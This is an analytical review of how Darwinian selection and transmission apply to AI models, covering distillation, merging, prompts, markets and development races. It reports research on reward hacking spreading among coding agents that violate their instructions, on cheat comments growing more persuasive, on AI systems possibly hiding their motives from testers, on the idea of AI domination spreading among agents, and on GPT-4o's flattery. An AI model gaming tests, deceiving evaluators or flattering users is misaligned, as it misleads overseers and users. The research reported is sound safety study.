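The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he places populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how closely they resemble the standard, or "paradigmatic", cases in biology.

One dimension is copying accuracy. Animal and plant cells generally make at most one lasting error for every ten billion DNA letters they copy, which preserves useful traits but still leaves some variation. Computers can copy a model's weights perfectly, so nearly all variation among AI models comes from deliberate changes.

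Another condition is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every possible design. On a smooth landscape, small changes in design make small differences to fitness, so selection can improve a design step by step. On a rugged one, a slightly altered copy of a successful design may be useless.

Evolution is also more Darwinian if success depends on an individual's intrinsic features rather than on luck or circumstances. Internet Explorer succeeded partly because Microsoft prevented users from removing it, which had little to do with how good the browser was.

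A rough placement of the three AI populations might look like this:

| Population | Fidelity of copying | Fitness landscape | Role of intrinsic features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight family** | Exact copies, plus deliberate changes | Fairly smooth for light fine-tuning | Moderate, since a famous developer also attracts users |
| **Successive closed models** | Low when the developer starts again | Rugged for large redesigns | Moderate, since price and bundling matter |
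| **Agents with their own prompts and memories** | High for copied files, lower for rewritten ones | Uncertain, since a few words can change behaviour | High if all agents get the same tasks |

Among existing models, the open-weight family probably comes closest to the standard cases of Darwinian evolution. Agents could come closer if the differences between them lasted and they went through many generations.

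### Domesticated AI

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and that natural selection would therefore tend to make AI systems selfish. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that he switches between two meanings of natural selection. AI development may involve selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, but the tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, in which no one decides which individuals reproduce.

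Biologists usually consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI models still meet this criterion, because people decide which systems to develop, release and discard. Breeders produced meek, obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing, and developers can select against aggression in AI systems in the same way. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, because the result depends on what the breeders want. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

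Boudry and Friederich also place AI far from the paradigmatic cases of Darwinian evolution because engineers vary their designs deliberately, sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and borrow ideas across lineages. This description fits closed models better than open-weight families, in which many derivatives are modest changes to one parent. Laufer and colleagues found that merged models, which combine more than one parent, are much rarer than other derivatives. But training data and methods also pass between lineages, which a family tree of weights doesn't show.

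Agents that vary themselves purposefully can still develop the wrong behaviour. Lo and Zhao show that if self-improving agents test their variants for the wrong thing, generating more variants only makes them reach the wrong behaviour sooner, while their scores keep improving. Natural selection acting on real results can eventually correct the population, but it may take a long time.

### Breeding for intelligence

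In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. Their breeder scenario corresponds to domestication, and their ecosystem scenario to what Boudry and Friederich call "going feral", when a population escapes human control over its reproduction. They agreed that the difference between the two scenarios matters but thought the comparison with farm animals was falsely reassuring.

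*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts AI development with the breeding of animals and plants. Breeders selected traits that don't affect people's ability to control reproduction, such as higher milk yield, which doesn't help a cow escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because of their superior cognitive ability. Imperfect control makes the problem worse because it favours systems that can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence, so evolved systems might not need to be very intelligent to do harm.

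The contrast between AI models and livestock is too simple, because breeders also selected for tameness. The institute notes that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control. Developers could likewise select AI models for obedience along with intelligence, but success would depend on how well they can measure obedience in a system that may be smarter than its testers.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also objected that nobody is in charge of breeding open-weight models, so the process is closer to ecology than to animal breeding. Hobbyists, companies and criminals all decide which versions to copy, and some prefer versions that hold users' attention or evade filters.

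### Boudry's reply

Boudry replied in a July 2026 PNAS commentary, "Domesticated, not feral". The longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that selection by many people is still breeding, since thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central plan. Boudry adds that because breeders have different tastes, AI systems should be less likely to all evolve in the same dangerous direction. If criminals breed AI systems for crime, Boudry attributes the harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution.

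Boudry gives a similar answer about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program whose agents rewrite their own code. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard such programs as a step towards an ecosystem, but people chose the coding tests that determine which of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents have offspring.

Boudry disputes the claim that intelligence erodes control by pointing to chess programs, which developers have improved for decades without making them harder to control. This shows that skill doesn't automatically produce a wish to escape, and Boudry has the better argument on that point. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas a general-purpose agent that writes software and persuades people has skills that would also help it evade control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have the better argument about what such systems will be able to do.

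Boudry does expect some AI systems to go feral eventually, through an accident or malice. He predicts that this would lead to a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Past domestication wouldn't prevent AI systems from going feral. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, describes populations that returned to the wild even though domestication had made them less fit for life there.

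### The limits of testing by behaviour

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour and can't test for every rare failure. For example, if a model fails disastrously on one task in 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem, but a million tasks in actual use would produce about ten disasters.

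In *What Does AI Want?*, a further response, Boudry accepts that developers will have to test AI systems by their behaviour, but notes that breeders judged dogs in the same way for millennia. The comparison overlooks that an AI system, unlike a dog, might work out how people are selecting it and hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich had acknowledged this possibility, but replied that such a system must already be selfish, so selection can't be what made it selfish. That is a fair objection to Hendrycks's explanation, but it doesn't make behavioural tests more reliable.

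The reply in PNAS also states that current AI systems have already copied themselves without human help. Self-copying would make an ecosystem scenario possible, but it isn't enough for evolution. Most computer viruses copy themselves without producing new variants, as Boudry and Friederich point out. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), LaBar, Adami and Hintze searched three billion random programs in a digital world called Avida and found 170 that could copy themselves. After experimenting with these programs, they concluded that a self-copying program is likely, but not certain, to be able to evolve.

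### Words, facts and precaution

The dispute over whether open-weight models have "many breeders" or live in an "ecology" is mostly about definitions. Both sides agree that many people select these models for different purposes, and the choice of label doesn't affect what those people will copy. Whether selection by people counts as Darwinian is also mostly a matter of definition. It is more useful to ask whether the people who choose a model can recognize harmful behaviour and will stop copying the model when they do.

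Whether deception helps an AI system spread is also a question of fact. Boudry argues that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving people and that developers retrain any that do. This may hold for deception that developers detect. But if people choose which systems to copy by judging their answers, a system that convincingly overstates what it has done may be copied more. Researchers could investigate this by tracking which versions leave descendants. They could also measure whether models become harder to control as developers select them for ability. Rana and Singh's audit would help show how close a group of agents is to evolving without human direction.

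The remaining disagreement is about how to act before the answers are known. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the principle, saying that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm, and gives the examples of opposition to nuclear power and to Golden Rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He acknowledges a case for special caution about irreversible catastrophes, but doubts forecasts that assume AI systems will have the drives of evolved animals.

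Both sides nevertheless support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The ban would have few drawbacks if such agents have few legitimate uses. Their disagreement about precaution matters more for measures with greater drawbacks, such as the complete, centralized human control over the reproduction of AI systems that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want. That control would be hard to reconcile with letting anyone download and modify a model's weights.

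## What AI systems inherit through weights and through text

Choosing which AI models get copied would only partly determine what later models are like, because descendants differ from their parents. The Price equation separates the effect of selection from that of transmission. Selection is the covariance between a trait and f/f̄, a parent's number of offspring relative to the average, and transmission is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring.

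Suppose model A has an honesty score of 0.9 and leaves two descendants, while model B scores 0.5 and leaves eight. Fine-tuning then raises each descendant's score 0.1 above its parent's. The parents average 0.70. If the descendants were exact copies, two would score 0.9 and eight would score 0.5, for an average of 0.58, so selection contributes −0.12. Fine-tuning contributes +0.10, which makes the new average 0.68. A developer who compared each new model with its parent would find an improvement in all ten, even though the average fell from 0.70 to 0.68.

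*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* derives the Price equation by counting offspring. Parent i has score zᵢ and fᵢ offspring, whose scores average zᵢ + dᵢ. If f̄ is the mean number of offspring per parent, the next generation's average score is the mean of (fᵢ/f̄)(zᵢ + dᵢ) over all parents. Subtracting the old average, z̄, leaves two terms. The first, the mean of (fᵢ/f̄)zᵢ minus z̄, is the covariance between fᵢ/f̄ and zᵢ, because fᵢ/f̄ averages 1. The second, the mean of (fᵢ/f̄)dᵢ, is the transmission term. The derivation doesn't depend on genes, so the equation also applies to weights, prompts and habits. Analysts can also nest the equation to separate selection among developers from selection within each one.

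Selection can change the average score only if the models' scores differ, but transmission can change it even when they are all the same. Suppose A's descendants again leave two copies each and B's leave eight, and fine-tuning again adds 0.1, up to a maximum score of 1. The average rises to 0.72. Selection subtracts only 0.06 this time, because A's line has shrunk to two models in ten. Over many generations, a small but steady change in transmission can outweigh strong selection among a few variants.

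### Fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model starts with all the weights of one parent model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-8 add-on is the product of two thin tables that together contain 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original table. *EvoPref* (2026) cites a method called DARE, whose developers found that 90–99% of the changes fine-tuning made to a language model's weights were redundant.

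A derived model inherits its parent's behaviour less faithfully than its weights, because people usually fine-tune a model to change what it does. Changes between parent and derived models tend to go in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues found that when derived models on Hugging Face had a different licence from their parents, 84% of the changes followed a single ordering, roughly from commercial and restrictive licences to permissive ones. Derived models also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, with a strong shift towards English, and their documentation was about half as long.

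Because these changes are in the same direction, they add up even if no model leaves more descendants than another. Random changes would mostly cancel out, and the transmission term would be close to zero. Some derivatives of Google's Gemma, for instance, carry licences without Gemma's restrictions on use. The new label may not change what the original licence legally requires, but someone who downloads the derivative might never learn about the restrictions.

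The family trees show how many derivatives a model has, but not how many people use them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) gives a rough idea of use. It attributes 21% of downloads on Hugging Face to ordinary fine-tunes, 16% to models with continued pretraining, and 4% to compressed versions. Derived models are therefore a large part of what people copy.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's output instead of receiving its weights. The student can have a different design from the teacher and can learn from several teachers at once. One would expect it to inherit only what the output reveals, such as the teacher's style or way of solving problems.

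In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can also pass on a trait through text that doesn't mention it. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of properly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before fine-tuning. They called this subliminal learning. In their experiments, it happened only when the teacher and student started from the same base model or closely matched ones.

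Their mathematical explanation shows why a common starting point helps. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small change Δ. Its outputs on any input then change by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. If a student with the same starting weights takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore can't move the student away from the teacher's other traits, though it might not move the student noticeably towards them either.

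*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiments and confirmed the original claims, but the strength of the effect varied between traits and tasks, and one model showed almost no effect.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training, 50% after training at LoRA rank 32, and only 10% after training at rank 512. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A rank-32 student trained with one system prompt mentioned wolves only 13% of the time without it. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared.

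Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it with full fine-tuning, in a small model called Pythia-160M. They also found it between models that had no common starting point. The table shows how often a student named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than every control student, and the median rise among the students that did:

| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
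|---|---|---|
| **The same trained model** | 97% | 35.3 points |
| **Initial weights, but not the order of training data** | 47% | 6.0 points |
| **Neither initial weights nor data order** | 19% | 0.8 points |
| **Different sizes of Pythia** | 18% | 1.9 points |
| **Different designs (Pythia and OLMo)** | 14% | 2.5 points |

A common origin is therefore not necessary for transfer, but it makes a large difference. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also required so much training that the student became worse at ordinary language. This may be why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models. For example, an OLMo student named cats 1.5% of the time before training on a Qwen teacher's numbers and 1.7% after.

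Some of the signal lies in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. The teacher's preference had changed how often it produced each number, and a student that learned those frequencies picked up part of the preference.

Transfer between different models was more consistent in a second kind of distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The student can learn from the probability the teacher gives to "bear" even if the word never appears in the text. Excluding animal names when comparing the two models' probabilities greatly reduced the effect.

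Skills can transfer in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model got better at counting letters by training on those answers. A student with a different base model did not improve, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.8% for the untrained model.

The copying is imprecise as well as weak. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes acquire a preference similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. Distillation can therefore spread a trait through a population of models and produce new variants of it at the same time.

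### What remains after ten generations

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each student was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on numbers its predecessor had generated. All of the original teachers' answers to questions about animals mentioned owls. The share fell to 56% in the first generation and 21% in the tenth, while the base model without this training never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

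Each model had exactly one successor, so selection played no part and the transmission term accounts for the whole decline. In the last five generations, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell by about 7% of its previous value per generation. Selection could offset a loss of that size if developers copied models with the owl preference slightly more often than others. Three chains are too few to show what usually happens, and Vo and colleagues chose two of them because the teachers in those chains produced plenty of usable training data.

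Eight teachers that differed only in random choices made during training expressed the preference equally strongly, but the share of their output that passed the numbers-only filter ranged from 1.5% to 97%. One teacher answered mostly in words, so its students had little data to learn from and its line lost the trait. A filter meant only to clean the data can therefore act as selection if developers build later models on whatever passes it.

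The owl preference also persisted in models whose answers no longer showed it. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still differed from the base model's in the same direction as the teachers' did. Adding this difference to the base model's activity made it mention owls, even without the system prompt. A developer who tested only the models' answers without the prompt would have concluded that the trait had disappeared.

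Nothing in these chains made the trait stronger. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) looked for traits that do strengthen when models are repeatedly trained on their predecessors' output. With ordinary fine-tuning, traits such as flattery mostly faded or stayed the same. Traits could grow reliably when the researchers kept training one model to prefer its own outputs, but not when they restarted from the original model in each cycle. Developers who start each generation from a clean base model therefore have some protection against traits that strengthen over generations.

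### Merging

A merged model inherits weights from two or more parents. The simplest method averages the parents' weights one by one, and it works best when the parents are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Two networks trained separately may perform the same task with their internal parts in a different order, so averaging them mixes unrelated parts. Starting from the same base model keeps the parts aligned, and *EvoPref* cites evidence that such models lie in a connected region of good solutions.

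If averaging two models' weights also averages their traits, merging reduces variation, a problem that troubled early Darwinians. Suppose half the models score 0.9 for honesty and half score 0.5, and every new model is the average of two parents chosen at random. A quarter will score 0.9, half 0.7 and a quarter 0.5. The mean is the same, but the variance has halved, and it halves again in each later generation. Selection would soon have little variation to act on. Genes avoid this problem because parents pass them on whole instead of blending them.

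Evolutionary merging brings back some of the variety. It combines models, tests the offspring and uses the best ones as parents in the next round. *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (2026) builds on a method that pairs models at random and produces one offspring from each pair. The new version mixes the parents separately in each layer, using their test scores and how sparse each layer is, so an offspring can resemble one parent in its early layers and the other in its late ones. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) also lets the boundaries between the parents' contributions evolve, and changes the scoring so that different kinds of solution can coexist.

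All of this is selective breeding, because people set the tests. But merging can spread a harmful trait beyond the lineage in which it arose. Someone who merges a model for its mathematical skill also gets some of the other changes from its fine-tuning, which the other parent model's developer may never have tested for.

### Prompts that people breed

AI systems also inherit traits through text. Computers copy prompts, memory files and shared records exactly, but the behaviour these texts produce depends on the model that reads them. An exact copy of a prompt can therefore fail to pass on a trait.

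People have deliberately evolved prompts for several years. In Promptbreeder, a 2023 program from Google DeepMind, a language model rewrites a population of prompts, and the program keeps the versions that do well on practice questions. The program also evolves the instructions that guide the rewriting. The model's weights never change, and a prompt's fitness depends entirely on the questions the developers chose.

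*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of evolution to study a different measure of fitness, how widely an idea spread among AI agents. In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one started out promoting an idea. The researchers counted another agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

A fondness for whales spread more easily than harmful ideas did. The idea that AI systems should dominate people spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideas rarely got far when they had to pass through a single intermediary to reach the rest of the group. A brief warning in their instructions made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. That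 seems fair, since even texts selected for their ability to spread were easy to stop.

### Chains of retelling

Text can also change a great deal without anyone deliberately selecting variants. In a transmission chain, each agent reads a text and passes its own version to the next. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a chain of 50 agents that retold a story. The story stayed stable for long stretches and then changed in bursts. The word "magic" lasted through almost the whole chain, while "learn" disappeared after a few retellings.

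Every version in such a chain has exactly one successor, so the selection term is zero and only transmission can change the text. Transmission alone can still produce a result that looks like selection. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) borrows the idea of an "attractor" from research on human culture, meaning a form that different texts converge on because the people or models retelling them alter them in similar ways. If each retelling moves a story halfway towards a cheerfulness of 0.8, then after five retellings a story that began at 0.2 is at 0.78 and one that began at 1.0 is at 0.81. An observer who saw only the final versions might think that cheerful stories had outcompeted the rest, even though every story left the same number of copies.

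### Personas that seemed to spread themselves

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched through hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to investigate cases of what people called "LLM-induced psychosis". The reports described AI personas, often fascinated by spirals, that seemed to encourage users to post texts that would produce similar personas in other people's conversations.

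*Persona Parasitology* derives predictions from the comparison with parasites. On this view, the pattern of text reproduces, and the persona is only a symptom. A persona could be sincerely friendly while the text behind it spreads because of what the text leads users to do, so judging the persona's intentions would reveal little about the risk.

The amount of harm should then depend on how the text spreads. A persona in a long private relationship needs a user who keeps coming back, so selection should favour personas that do little damage. A persona that spreads through public posts needs the user to function only long enough to post. Text that reaches new models through their training data needs no user once someone has uploaded it. According to *Persona Parasitology*, different routes should therefore produce distinct strains, and it would be evidence against strong selection if the phenomenon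 still looked uniform in late 2026.

One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* argued that training produces these behaviours directly and that copying a model's weights introduces no errors, so there is no variation for selection to act on. This is true of weights, but users and models rewrite text all the time, so selection may still act on text. Another commenter saw the retirement of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model involved in many of the cases, as the end of new cases at scale. A moderator of one Reddit forum estimated that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number, and someone who had tracked individual cases found only about half still active.

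These are impressions, not systematic counts, and a decline fits both explanations. The personas would disappear with GPT-4o if that model tended to produce them, but also if they were like parasites adapted to it alone. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with a dated archive of the texts that showed which derived from which, and whether versions that changed to suit newer models left more descendants.

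The results of Papadopoulos and colleagues are some evidence against common descent. The texts they evolved kept developing the same themes of consciousness, persistence and resonance, largely regardless of the idea each text was promoting. Similar personas in unrelated conversations could therefore reflect an attractor in the models, so resemblance alone does not show that one persona descended from another.

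### Cheating that passes between agents

The best evidence for unplanned spread concerns reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade getting around the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In some conditions, an agent could also read a shared record of its teammates' work. The figures below come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

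| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| **Nothing, because it worked alone** | 7% |
| **Only honest work by teammates** | 4% |
| **A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted** | 94% |
| **The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance** | 68% |
| **A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it** | 34% |

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, apparently because their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid removed that sentence from the instructions, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

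Models differed widely. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat between 52% and 85% of the time, depending on the number of examples, while GPT-5.5 copied it less than 1% of the time. Together, these results don't show that one company's models are safer in general.

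Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% within three more rounds. Over the whole experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warnings.

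Little of the cheating habit carried over beyond the conversation in which an agent acquired it. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

### Selection or contagion

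Whether this spread counts as selection depends partly on what we count as an individual. If the individuals are agents, each agent's only successor in the next round is itself, so the Price equation assigns the entire rise in cheating to transmission, as it would the spread of a cold through a fixed group of people. If the individuals are pieces of submitted code, a submission's offspring are the later submissions that imitate it. Cheating submissions have more offspring than honest ones, so the selection term is positive.

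Contagion needs only exposure, whereas selection requires that some variants spread better than others because of how they differ. Vaid tested whether a behaviour spreads because of what it achieves by showing agents the same cheat and changing only whether the record listed it as accepted or rejected. When it was listed as accepted, 96% of agents copied it, compared with 68% when it was listed as rejected. The cheat's apparent success therefore made a difference, but most agents copied it even when told that it had failed. Some of them may have done so because it still showed how to pass a test that no correct solution could pass.

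Hu and colleagues derived a formula for when a rare cheat will grow. Suppose each agent sees k earlier submissions that passed the test, and cheats have a small share x of these. About kx of the agents will see one cheat, and a fraction θ of those will copy it successfully. If honest attempts pass at a rate u, the share of cheats among the next passing submissions is about kθx/u. Cheating therefore grows if

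R = kθ/u > 1

With five examples and a copying rate of 8%, R is 0.8 when half of all honest attempts pass, so the cheat fades. On harder tasks, where only a fifth of honest attempts pass, R is 2 and the cheat spreads. The copying rate is the same in both cases, but the harder test removes more of the honest attempts that compete with the cheat. In the formula, θ measures contagion and u measures this selection.

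Cheats also seem to become more transmissible as agents pass them on. Hu and colleagues let copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro learn from one another's submissions on hard tasks. With each step, the comments in the cheating code became more persuasive in presenting it as legitimate. When other models retried a test they had failed, 83% of Qwen3-235B agents and 25% of GPT-5.5 agents cheated after seeing code from the sixth step, compared with 16% and 5% after seeing code from the original source. The original source was a much smaller model, so Gemini's better writing may explain part of the difference. But if versions with a convincing excuse leave more copies than those without, selection is acting on the text, even though nobody designed it to.

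The spread of a behavior can also lead to selection among agents. Hu and colleagues had programs assign each task to one of four agents based on the agents' past work and test results. Several of these programs chose the cheating agent more often than they chose an honest version of it. If a company then ran more copies of the agents that received the most work, cheating would spread through the company's choices as well as through imitation.

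Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set would have lasting effects. If it did, a habit that now disappears when the conversation ends could become part of a model's weights and pass to all its descendants. The experiments with number lists suggest that removing the visible cheats from the training data might not prevent this when the new model and the agents that cheated share a base model.

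## Selection on training runs, developers and markets

A company can favour one kind of AI system while the market favours another. Biologists call it multilevel selection when selection acts on individuals and groups at the same time. The Price equation can separate the effects of selection at the two levels.

### A trait that loses in every firm and gains overall

Suppose developers X and Y each run 100 AI systems, some careful and some careless. Careless systems finish more tasks, so both developers copy them faster. Customers are moving from Y to X, so X copies both kinds faster than Y does. At X, each careful system becomes 2.0 systems on average, and each careless one becomes 2.2. At Y, the averages are 1.0 and 1.2.

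| Developer | Careful systems | Careless systems | Careful share before | Careful share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 80 → 160 | 20 → 44 | 80% | 78.4% |
| **Y** | 20 → 20 | 80 → 96 | 20% | 17.2% |
| **Both** | 100 → 180 | 100 → 140 | 50% | 56.25% |

The share of careful systems falls at both firms but still rises overall, because the firm with the larger share of them grows faster. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System* (Chuang, 2009) demonstrated it in artificial groups of bacteria.

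To separate the two effects, let p be the careful share at a firm, Δp the change in that share, and w the firm's growth relative to the average. *The Price Equation Program* gives the change in the overall share as

change in p̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

where E is the average over firms. X grows by a factor of 2.04 and Y by 1.16, so w is 1.275 for X and 0.725 for Y. The covariance, which measures selection between firms, is (1.275 × 0.8 + 0.725 × 0.2)/2 − 0.5 = +0.0825. The second term measures selection within firms and comes to −0.02. Together they give the rise of 6.25 percentage points.

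Selection between firms works only if the firms differ. If X and Y had both started with 50 careful systems, the covariance would have been zero and the careful share could only have fallen. The effect is also temporary. If all four growth rates stayed the same, the careful share would peak at 68% after five rounds, when X would own 94% of the systems. It would then decline as careless systems spread inside X, and drop below half in the fifteenth round. For careful systems to keep their advantage, new differences between firms have to keep arising, for example when founders leave X and take only careful systems with them.

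The calculation doesn't show what caused the change, as *Beyond formal equivalence* points out. If careful systems double and careless ones replace themselves at either firm, the covariance is +0.06, even though belonging to X makes no difference to any system. Contextual analysis instead estimates the effect of the group after allowing for each individual's own trait. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* used it for this reason to study aggressive mating. In the original example, a system of either type leaves one more copy at X than at Y, so the firm does matter. But the difference might arise because X has more computing power, and two firms are too few to tell.

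### Four levels of selection in AI

Boudry notes that developers already vary and select AI systems at several levels, from prompts to whole models. Rivalry between companies and between states adds two more:

| Level | What people copy | What counts as fitness | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Versions within a training run** | Saved weights | Scores on internal tests | The training team |
| **Models within a developer** | Weights, data and training methods | Test results, user ratings, cost and revenue | Managers, influenced by customers |
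| **Developers within a market** | Business and safety practices | Revenue and investment | Customers, investors and regulators |
| **States in rivalry** | Laws, subsidies and military uses | Economic and military strength | No one in particular |

The table leaves out individual weight updates, which are selection only in a loose sense.

The levels came into conflict in April 2025, when flattery helped an update to GPT-4o get chosen for release but harmed OpenAI once the public noticed. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well in trials with users, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

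Users can also keep a model in use when its developer wants to replace it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many people objected that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. GPT-4o then stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

OpenAI could reverse the April update quickly because the flattery was obvious and people knew whose model it was. Markets correct developers less well when users like a harmful trait or when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Selection between developers is also slow, since a company can compare many candidate models in the time it takes one competitor to fail. And because there are only a handful of leading developers, luck strongly affects which of them grow.

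Selection has even fewer opportunities to act on states. Governments imitate one another's policies, but a state rarely disappears because its AI policy was worse than a rival's. Rivalry between states can still affect AI systems by changing what governments reward. If a government relaxes its safety rules to help its developers keep up with foreign ones, it changes which models are selected at every level below.

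### Evolutionary models of development races

In 2020 The Anh Han and colleagues published an evolutionary model of a race between AI developers, which Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, later extended. Developers compete in pairs. One type always takes safety precautions, at a cost c per round, and the other never does and works s times as fast. The model has four further rules:

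- In each round, the two developers share a market benefit b in proportion to their speed.
- With probability q, customers find out that a developer is unsafe and buy nothing from it in that round.
- The first developer to complete W steps wins a prize B, and developers that finish together share it.
- If an unsafe developer wins, a disaster wipes out all its gains with probability p.

Developers then tend to copy whichever type earns more. The table shows a short race of 100 steps and a long race of a million, both with the values Cimpeanu and colleagues used for the other parameters (c = 1, b = 4, B = 10,000, s = 1.5 and q = 50%).

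| Average gain per round | Short race, 60% disaster risk | Long race, 20% disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe against safe** | 51.0 | 1.01 |
| **Safe against unsafe** | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| **Unsafe against safe** | 60.5 | 0.97 |
| **Unsafe against unsafe** | 30.6 | 1.21 |

The short race is a prisoner's dilemma, so unsafe development spreads. In the long race, the prize hardly matters, and customers' distrust makes safety the better choice whether the opponent is safe or unsafe, even though two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones.

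When the prize outweighs everything else, each developer in an unsafe pair earns s(1 − p) times as much per round as each developer in a safe pair, because the unsafe pair finishes s times as fast. Developers as a group therefore do better with safety if p is above 1 − 1/s. But in a population that is half safe and half unsafe, an unsafe developer earns 3s(1 − p) times as much as a safe one, because it also wins the whole prize against safe opponents. Selection favours safety in that population only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe development tends to spread even though developers as a group would do better with safety, and Han and colleagues see a need for safety regulation in this range.

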